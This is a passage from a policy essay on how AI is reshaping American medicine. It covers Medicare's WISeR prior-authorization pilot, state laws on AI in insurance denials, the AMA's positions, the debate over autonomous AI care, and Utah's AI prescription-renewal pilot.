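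The pilot covers 41 types of service, of which steroid injections for back pain are the most common. Private technology companies review the requests, using AI if they wish. Doctors can skip the request and treat the patient first, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. But the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the doctor may not be paid for the work.

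The companies earn money from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from what Medicare would typically have spent on the refused treatment and gives the company a share of it. Medicare, by contrast, pays its ordinary contractors the cost of doing the review, whatever they decide.

CMS has added safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and none if the refusal is overturned. CMS audits decisions, and a poor score reduces the company's pay.

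The penalties look weak compared with the incentive to refuse treatment. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%. If the company's share for one refused treatment is $100, a low score would cost it $5 to $10, while a successful appeal would cost it all $100. But if doctors challenged only one wrongful refusal in eight, the company would keep its fee for the other seven. CMS can also end a company's contract, which is a stronger threat if the company believes CMS would do it.

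The launch went badly:

- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some of them for 23 days. The limit was three days.
- In Arizona, the reviewer had sent no decision letters at all by late February.
- In Washington, doctors complained of blank letters, and CMS questioned the reviewer's pattern of denials.
- In Ohio, the reviewer missed two deadlines for opening its website. Before the launch it had told CMS that its software was unfinished, so it would approve everything for the time being, because "auto-affirming is the only path available".

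Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* describes the CMS warning letters that document the first three cases and the missed deadlines. Hanson also reports a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete now needed four to eight weeks for approval alone. EFF's records include a complaint from someone who had watched three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for an answer about a spinal procedure. Complaints on a feedback form can't show how common such cases were, but the delays in CMS's letters make the complaints believable.

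Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and the one in Washington refused more than it approved. Private Medicare plans refuse about 6% of requests, but CMS chose these services because it thought doctors often misused them, so the comparison is unfair.

The best evidence on the pilot's effect is a study in *JAMA* by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues. They used electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

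Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly. That makes it less likely that something else was reducing care in those states. Levin-Scherz also notes that the data included patients who were not on Medicare. If their care did not change, the fall among Medicare patients was larger than the study reported.

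Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also cannot show how much AI contributed, because the pilot introduced an approval requirement, a backlog and AI review together. Some doctors may have stopped asking for approval, and some patients may have been waiting for it. The narrowing gap could reflect a clearing backlog or, as Barnett suggests, doctors quickly adapting to the new rules. If they adapted by filling in the forms better, Medicare may end up paying for much the same care with more paperwork.

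The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office decided that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting, though the health department considered it only guidance. In June a Republican-led House committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11, and Democrats, who proposed the repeal, take control of both chambers in January. EFF reports that CMS has considered extending the requirement to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

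Government payers elsewhere also check on doctors. In South Korea nearly everyone has the same public insurance, and the public agency that reviews claims is not paid a share of what it refuses. The doctor there who felt threatened by its prescribing reports shows that a payer without a profit motive can still make doctors feel controlled. WISeR adds a private company that earns more when it refuses, which makes it harder for doctors to trust a refusal even when it is right.

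### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) took effect in January 2025. *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (Macasero, 2025) reported that insurers in the state had denied about a quarter of claims the year before. Under the Act, only a licensed physician or other qualified clinician may make the final decision that care is not medically necessary, according to *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026).

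Other states have followed. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* counts seven with new rules in 2026, and the American Medical Association has summarised those that Arizona, Nebraska and Texas passed in 2025. Here is a selection:

| State | What the law requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| California | A qualified clinician decides on medical necessity, and AI is never the sole means of refusing care | In force since January 2025 |
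| Arizona | The plan's medical director reviews each medical necessity denial individually and uses independent judgement | Passed in 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI is never the sole basis for refusing care, and plans disclose that they use it | Passed in 2025 |
| Texas | No automated system makes a refusal, "wholly or partly" | Passed in 2025 |
| Washington | Only clinicians refuse care on medical grounds, and insurers report refusals that AI helped with | In force since June 2026 |
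| Indiana | AI is never the sole basis for downcoding a claim | In force since July 2026 |
| Utah | Insurers publish their approval and denial figures and disclose their use of AI | From January 2027 |

According to Holland & Knight (2026), these laws share the principle that insurers may use AI to assist them but not as the sole basis for refusing care. Most are easy to comply with, because a clinician who signs whatever the software recommends satisfies their wording. If ProPublica's report is accurate, Cigna's doctors were already doing this. A reviewer with several hundred files to get through may check the software's work no more closely than the rushed breast radiologists did. Texas's wording is stricter, since a recommendation that influences the reviewer could count as making the decision "partly". Utah's published figures may do more than either rule, because outsiders could see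 which insurers refuse unusually often.

The laws also protect the judgement of the insurer's reviewer rather than that of the treating doctor. They keep the algorithm from replacing the reviewer, but the reviewer can still overrule the doctor who examined the patient. Freidson could say that medicine has kept control, since one doctor is judging another. McKinlay and Stoeckle would object that the insurer pays the reviewer.

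Many patients fall outside these laws because federal law largely prevents states from regulating private Medicare plans and the insurance that big employers fund themselves. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 also seeks to override most state laws on AI, according to KFF Health News. Both Republican and Democratic states have kept passing such laws.

### What employers do

Most American doctors now work for somebody else. Estimates differ with the definition, but the Physicians Advocacy Institute, a doctors' group, put the share working for hospitals or other companies at nearly 78% in January 2024. A more conservative count found that just over half of all doctors were employees, including 66% of those under 40. In 1985, 47% of the youngest doctors were employees, a figure McKinlay's side thought alarming.

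Some of these employers are also insurers. UnitedHealth employed or controlled more than 53,000 doctors in 2021, about 5% of the American total and more than any of the largest hospital systems. Such a company can build its coverage rules into the software its doctors use to place orders, so they may never request prior authorization for a treatment it doesn't want to pay for. These cases would not appear in the figures on denials.

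Productivity targets are common and older than AI. RAND researchers examined 31 physician organisations in 2022 and found that the volume of work was the most common basis of a doctor's pay in more than 80% of them. AI can increase the pressure without a new order from a manager. Suppose note-writing software saves a doctor five minutes on each of 20 visits. A doctor whose pay depends on volume may use the 100 minutes to see five more patients, and the hospital can then treat 25 as the normal number.

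Employers can also monitor doctors. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records systems, gives its customers reports on how long doctors spend on notes and how much they work after hours. There is little public evidence on how many employers also track how often each doctor rejects the AI's advice, and even less on whether any have disciplined a doctor for it. There is also little on how many require doctors to use AI. Doctors complain that they have little say in which tools are chosen, but this doesn't show that anyone forces them to follow the advice.

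California's "No Robo Bosses Act" would bar employers in any occupation from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). In mid-September the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. On September 30 Newsom vetoed a separate bill that specifically protected clinicians who override decision support. He signed another that keeps professional judgement with the clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Californian doctors therefore have the legal authority to disagree with the software, but not the vetoed bill's specific protection from the consequences.

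### Doctors' own software

Doctors have started using AI to appeal insurers' refusals. A language-model assistant can read a refusal, find the supporting passages in the patient's record, look up the insurer's rules and draft an appeal in a minute or two. Several companies sell software for this. Appeals used to take so much staff time that most clinics let most refusals stand, so faster appeals could get more of them overturned even if insurers' rules stayed the same.

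In private Medicare plans, 12% of 3.2 million denials are appealed and 82% of those appeals succeed, which overturns about 310,000 denials. If doctors appealed half of the denials and won only 40% of the time, because these were weaker cases, they would overturn 640,000. Under WISeR the effect on the reviewer would be greater, since the company pays for handling every resubmission and earns at most one fee per patient. It may not be worth the company's while to refuse a request if it then has to review three well-documented letters.

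Doctors also use AI to write fuller notes from the start, and a note that mentions the four weeks of physical therapy gets through the insurer's check more easily. This helps honest doctors whose care was better than their paperwork, but it also helps dishonest ones. A fuller note can also support a higher bill, and insurers have their own software for downcoding such bills, a practice Indiana's new law limits. Both sides then have a reason to buy better software, and the notes may become less useful to the next doctor who reads them. No good study has yet measured how often AI-written appeals succeed or whether the fuller notes are more accurate.

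### Which theory fits

Light's theory fits insurers best. Payers gained a cheaper way to question doctors, and Medicare took it further than others would tolerate. Within a year of the launch of its WISeR pilot, hospitals, state legislatures, campaigners and members of both parties in Congress were pushing back. In 1988, Light listed the typical excesses of a system run by buyers, including obstructed access and paperwork. These closely match WISeR's first months, though the buyers may still have been right about the injections.

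The theory fits less well where it treats the state as one party among several. Here the federal government is the buyer, hires the reviewing companies and has issued an order against state AI laws, while state governments are the buyers' main opponents. Light's last stage, a new balance, has not arrived. The new laws mostly let doctors argue with a human being rather than giving them the power to decide.

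The proletarianization thesis was right about who doctors would work for, but its claim that employers would use machines to take over the work itself is still mostly a prediction. Corporatization describes employers' productivity targets well enough, but the targets came before AI. AI would be evidence for either theory only if employers started enforcing the software's advice, and they could do so without the public refusals that showed what insurers were doing.

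## How is the medical profession defending its role?

Individual doctors can do little about an insurer's software or an employer's productivity target, but they can do more together through associations, licensing laws and unions. The AMA took formal positions on AI in June, August, October and November 2026, and over those months it seemed to care less about keeping particular tasks and more about who assigns them.

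### What the AMA wants to keep

In June the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, declared that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", in the words of the AMA's announcement. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that delegates also asked for transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage.

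The August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is more flexible. The AMA wrote it with the Digital Medicine Society, a health technology nonprofit. It lists five "enduring responsibilities": keeping patients' trust through human contact, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and training the next generation. The AMA states that the aim is not "to preserve every task physicians perform today". Doctors would still weigh the evidence, deal with uncertainty and fit the decision to the patient. They would also help define which work stays with physicians and which can go to other staff, patients or software.

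The power to decide who does the work is close to what Freidson meant by professional dominance. An occupation with that power can give some of the work to others without losing control over it.

The framework is vague about the limits of the doctor's role. When the two organisations convened a meeting in May to prepare it, the agenda included setting out doctors' "non-delegable responsibilities" and "boundaries" (Digital Medicine Society, 2026). The published text has the subtitle "An Enduring Scope of Practice", but it names no task that only a doctor may do. A legislator could not tell from it whether software may renew a blood pressure prescription. The vagueness helps the AMA, since a list of things software cannot do would soon be out of date. Responsibility for the decision is the safest role for doctors to claim, because better software cannot take it away unless the law changes.

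The AMA has also taken positions on what doctors and AI should be called. It has declared that AI can augment physicians but should not be called a doctor, which it presents as a distinction between a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine. The AMA reports that its delegates voted in June to oppose the word "provider" as a term that includes physicians. Clear terms protect doctors' rank, but they also help patients, because someone who reads "your provider will reply shortly" can't tell whether to expect a doctor, a nurse or a program.

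In October the AMA went further than it had in June and published rules for AI that takes over clinical functions. The central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The AMA called this "licensure" and explained in a footnote that it meant permission for a system to do a defined job, not a licence to practise medicine. Delegates returned to the subject in November, and the AMA's report answered "Not AI" to the question in its headline, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

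### The argument for taking doctors out of the loop

Two days before the AMA's August framework became public, *JAMA* published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They concluded that autonomous AI will probably provide better care than physicians aided by AI.

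They argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, lists these as gathering information from the patient, making the diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to keep improving while doctors lose skill by relying on it. They write that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

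Emanuel and colleagues argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who corrects it "is likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance (quoted in Physicians Practice, 2026). This contradicts the common assumption that having a doctor check the software can only make it safer. They cite data from medicine and other fields.

A doctor who reviews a program's diagnoses can add more mistakes than they remove. Suppose the program gets 950 of 1,000 diagnoses right. The doctor catches 30 of the 50 mistakes but also overrules 5% of the correct answers, which adds about 48 new mistakes and raises the total from 50 to 68. At that catch rate, the review only helps if the doctor wrongly overrules fewer than about 3% of the correct answers. If the program were right 99% of the time and the doctor still caught 60% of its mistakes, the limit would be 0.6%.

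In Goh and colleagues' study of difficult cases, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who could consult it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 106 experiments from many fields. People and AI working together tended to outperform either alone when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Emanuel and colleagues are probably right that a doctor's approval doesn't automatically make care safer, but that doesn't mean hospitals should remove the doctor. The arithmetic counts every mistake equally, even though preventing one death is worth causing two unnecessary blood tests. It also assumes that the doctor's opinion replaces the program's. A hospital could instead treat disagreement between the two as a reason to order another test or ask a second doctor, much as the chest radiologists in Lebovitz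 and colleagues' study looked again at older scans.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji cites medicine's decades of work on quality improvement as a reason for caution. Reformers traditionally looked for processes associated with good outcomes, measured them and used the results to improve care. The five tasks in the *JAMA* article are processes of this kind. A program that chooses the right test more often will not help a patient who can't get to the laboratory, so programs should be judged by whether patients live longer or feel better.

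The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, gave Owens a weaker reply. Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also doubted that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine, which he called "an art." Chest pain is a poor example because treating a heart attack takes physical as well as cognitive work, and the article is about cognitive tasks. Defining medicine to exclude diagnosis also concedes a large part of the profession's work, since Whyte's own members spend much of their day diagnosing.

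Vinod Khosla, who wrote the article with Neal Khosla, is a venture capitalist whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Neal Khosla co-founded Curai, a company that sells AI-assisted primary care. Both would gain if hospitals and legislators believed them. This doesn't make them wrong, and the AMA has an interest in the opposite outcome.

The paper acknowledges that little is ready for the changes it predicts. According to epocrates' summary, insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and regulatory and liability rules assume human supervision. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's wider role delays the discussion of how to use it and pay for it.

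### What the law lets doctors defend

The AMA's statements bind nobody, but doctors have stronger protection in state law.

The profession's first defence is licensing. Each American state decides who may practise medicine, and usually requires a degree from an approved school and a series of examinations. The laws define medical practice so broadly that they cover almost any diagnosis or treatment. Practising without a licence is a crime, and states have used the charge mainly against alternative healers.

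A program that tells a woman she has a bladder infection and sends an antibiotic order to her pharmacy is arguably practising medicine. Software cannot be disciplined or imprisoned, so a case for practising without a licence would have to be against the company. This is one reason companies warn that their chatbots don't give medical advice, and why they prefer to have a doctor sign the order.

Many states also ban the corporate practice of medicine, so a company without a medical licence may not treat patients or control doctors' clinical decisions. Companies have long found ways around these bans. In a common arrangement, a friendly doctor owns the practice on paper while an investor's management company owns the equipment, employs the staff and takes most of the profit. In June the AMA adopted what it called some of its most specific guidance yet against such structures, according to Fierce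 Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Autonomous AI would make these arrangements unnecessary, because a company could treat patients without a doctor.

A model bill now offers companies exactly that. The Cicero Institute, a policy group that the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, posted the latest version of its AI Clinical Services Act in September. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa this year, and neither passed. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, who works on AI in health systems, describes how it would work:

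1. A company applies for a licence to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI, without a human supervising each case.
2. The state has 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence on the strength of its own sworn statement.
3. After two years the company can get a full licence if its AI does at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".
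4. A rule that materially restricts what the AI may do needs a two-thirds vote of a board that the governor appoints, and other licensing boards may not restrict the use of these services.

The company must name a doctor as medical director, but that doctor would not automatically be liable for what the AI does.

Under the AMA's October proposal, by contrast, a regulator would authorise each function of an AI system separately. For example, a system could be authorised to adjust insulin doses after evidence that it does this well, but that would not allow it to treat depression. The sponsors of the Cicero bill insist that oversight should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Bihorac answers that the bill's limits on damages and on new rules plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies.

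In a resolution submitted to the AMA in March (AMA, 2026), some doctors asked for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against letting the Federation of State Medical Boards make way for independently licensed AI. Oregon has already barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note by the law firm Quarles.

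### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in which AI legally takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax particular rules for companies that want to test something, made such an agreement with Doctronic rather than the state licensing the software.

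Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and human doctors were to review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Patients whose doctor has retired, or who can't afford a visit just to renew a prescription, may otherwise go without their medication.

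Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early figures. The AI declined to renew about 28 of every 100 requests and passed them to a doctor. The doctors agreed with it in about 19 of those cases and thought it too cautious in the other nine. At least one of two reviewing doctors found the authorisation appropriate in 97% of renewals.

The 97% is a generous measure, because a renewal passes even if one of the two doctors objects. If each doctor independently approved only 83% of the renewals, at least one of them would still approve 97%. The doctors also judged from the information that the AI had collected, so they could not easily notice a question it should have asked. However, in most cases where the first doctor wanted more information, the second thought it unnecessary, so doctors also disagree with each other about renewals.

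Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can now "tune the system" to approve more. That tuning is a medical decision about how much risk is acceptable, and the company makes it under state supervision without a treating doctor.

In May, Utah considered whether to require access to the patient's existing medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the information available in the pilot with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison, because a doctor covering for a colleague may approve forty renewals with little more than a drug name and a date. The AI should have to do better than that doctor, not an ideal one.

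In an article cited in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Whyte has argued that the pilot shows the need for physician oversight. Dinsmore, another law firm, also reports that several states have discussed similar programmes while others have restricted AI in healthcare. The decisions also affect other states, since patients travel and pharmacies transfer prescriptions. Quarles points out that a pharmacist in a state with no law on the subject may not know whether an AI's renewal is valid.

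In November, Utah's AI office produced a draft definition of proper human review for cases where a clinician stays involved. Bihorac expects bills on AI licences and test programmes to reach more legislatures in 2027, and lobbyists are already organising campaigns in several states.

### Examining software as if it were a doctor

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long decided whether a drug or device may be sold, while the states have licensed doctors. Software that acts like a clinician doesn't fit neatly into either system.

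In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered assessing devices with generative AI somewhat as regulators and hospitals assess physicians, Owens reports. The paper invites comments and changes no rules. The idea is appealing because the FDA normally tests a device against one stated purpose, such as finding lung nodules, while a language-model assistant may answer a question about a rash and then one about chemotherapy. Young doctors can't be tested on every possible patient either, so examiners check a sample of their knowledge, senior doctors watch them at work, and they get more freedom in stages.

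Examinations are a useful test of doctors partly because people's abilities go together. Someone who can manage a difficult case of heart failure can almost certainly read a drug label. Software can answer a hard question well and fail an easy one, so a sample of its answers is a less reliable guide to the rest. A company can also replace the model overnight, whereas a doctor usually changes little in a year. And one bad doctor harms some hundreds of patients before somebody notices, while one bad update could reach every user in a day. If the FDA borrowed from medical training to regulate this software, it would have to copy supervised practice more than the examination.

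The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The profession will face a harder problem if a federal agency judges a program by a doctor's standard and the program passes, because state boards will then find it more difficult to explain why only a human may do the job.

### Unions and medical bodies elsewhere

American doctors have mostly defended themselves through associations because competition law bars those in independent practice from bargaining collectively. Employed doctors, now the majority, may form unions. Unlike the AMA's statements, a union contract could forbid a hospital to discipline a doctor for overriding software, a protection that California's governor vetoed in September. So far nurses have protested more visibly than doctors. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association demonstrated against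 untested AI outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco.

The British Medical Association, which is both a union and a professional body, published principles for AI in healthcare in 2024. They ask for rigorous testing, staff and patient involvement in introducing the tools, and clear rules on legal liability. Most hospitals would say they agree with these modest requests. The association has fought much harder over physician associates, who see patients but train for less time than doctors. In 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended calling them "physician assistants", partly because patients mistook them for doctors. The American Medical Association's campaign over what to call AI is a similar dispute.

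Doctors can put strong pressure on a government by stopping work, as they did in South Korea. In February 2024 the government announced that medical schools would admit 2,000 more students a year, an increase of about 65%. Thousands of trainee doctors walked out, arguing that the extra students would get worse training and would not fill the unpopular specialties. Hospitals postponed operations, and the government eventually returned to the old number for 2026. The dispute was not about AI, but software that could handle a good part of diagnosis and prescribing would weaken future walkouts, which are powerful because hospitals have nobody else to do the work.

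The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, said in a 2019 statement that it prefers the term "augmented intelligence", as the AMA does, to stress that the technology should assist doctors. Under the federation's code of ethics, doctors must not change a sound medical judgement because someone instructs them to for non-medical reasons. This rule protects doctors better against a finance director's instructions than against pressure to follow accurate software, because the software's recommendations have a medical basis, even if it cannot explain them.

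### Does autonomy deserve protection?

Heyen and Salloch (2021), in *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support*, offer a defence that doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate than machines. They start from the German sociologist Ulrich Oevermann's theory of professional help. In this theory, the doctor works with the patient, without patronising him, on a problem he cannot solve alone. The doctor takes an interest in the patient's whole life, but only as far as the treatment requires, and applies general knowledge to his particular case.

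Suppose a bus driver with dizzy spells wants to know the cause but is most afraid of losing his licence. His doctor has to respect his choices while he depends on her, ask personal questions without becoming his friend, and apply research on dizziness while taking his job into account. Heyen and Salloch think that professionals have to live with these tensions and can't permanently resolve them in favour of one side, so no rule can replace their judgement. They worry that routine use of a decision tool will tempt doctors to enter the data without asking "How can I help you?" The tool may also produce findings the patient never asked for, such as a prediction of early death. They want doctors to use it only when the patient's own concern calls for it, which is possible only if the tool is not compulsory.

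This theory is a good account of what patients want from a doctor. But Heyen and Salloch wrote about tools that only the doctor uses, and language-model assistants can now ask the driver what worries him and discuss the answer for an hour. The theory also describes an ideal, and a doctor with ten minutes for the appointment may never hear about the bus.

Funer and Wiesing make a weaker but safer claim, defending discretion only for the patient's sake. They set aside matters of conscience, such as a doctor's refusal to perform abortions, which AI doesn't affect. For everything else, they concluded in 2024 that doctors still need autonomy "given existing limitations" of AI tools. If Emanuel and colleagues are right about a task, Funer and Wiesing's reasoning no longer supports the doctor's discretion in that task.

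Critics doubt that doctors use their autonomy mainly to benefit patients. State boards rarely use licensing laws to act against poor care. The AMA still resists letting nurse practitioners work more independently, although the evidence increasingly suggests that this improves access without lowering quality. More than two-thirds of the members of the AMA committee that advises Medicare on the relative pay for different medical services represent specialties, which earn more than primary care.

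Most of this evidence is about the profession's collective power to control numbers, prices and rivals. It is less relevant to whether the doctor treating the bus driver should be free to ignore a recommendation. Someone can consistently want to protect that freedom and reduce the profession's collective power. The two sometimes overlap, as when no colleague stopped the surgeons who kept doing the discredited knee operation.

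The AMA's October principle would be a fair way to settle individual cases if it applied to doctors as well. American doctors keep their licences largely by paying a fee, attending courses and staying out of serious trouble. Nobody routinely checks whether their diagnoses are right. If AI must demonstrate its performance to keep its authority, it is hard to explain why doctors should not. Bihorac asks for independent tests of AI on patients like those who will use it, with published results. Utah could start by putting a sample of doctors' ordinary renewals through the same review by two physicians. Without that figure, nobody can say whether 97% is better or worse than what patients get now.
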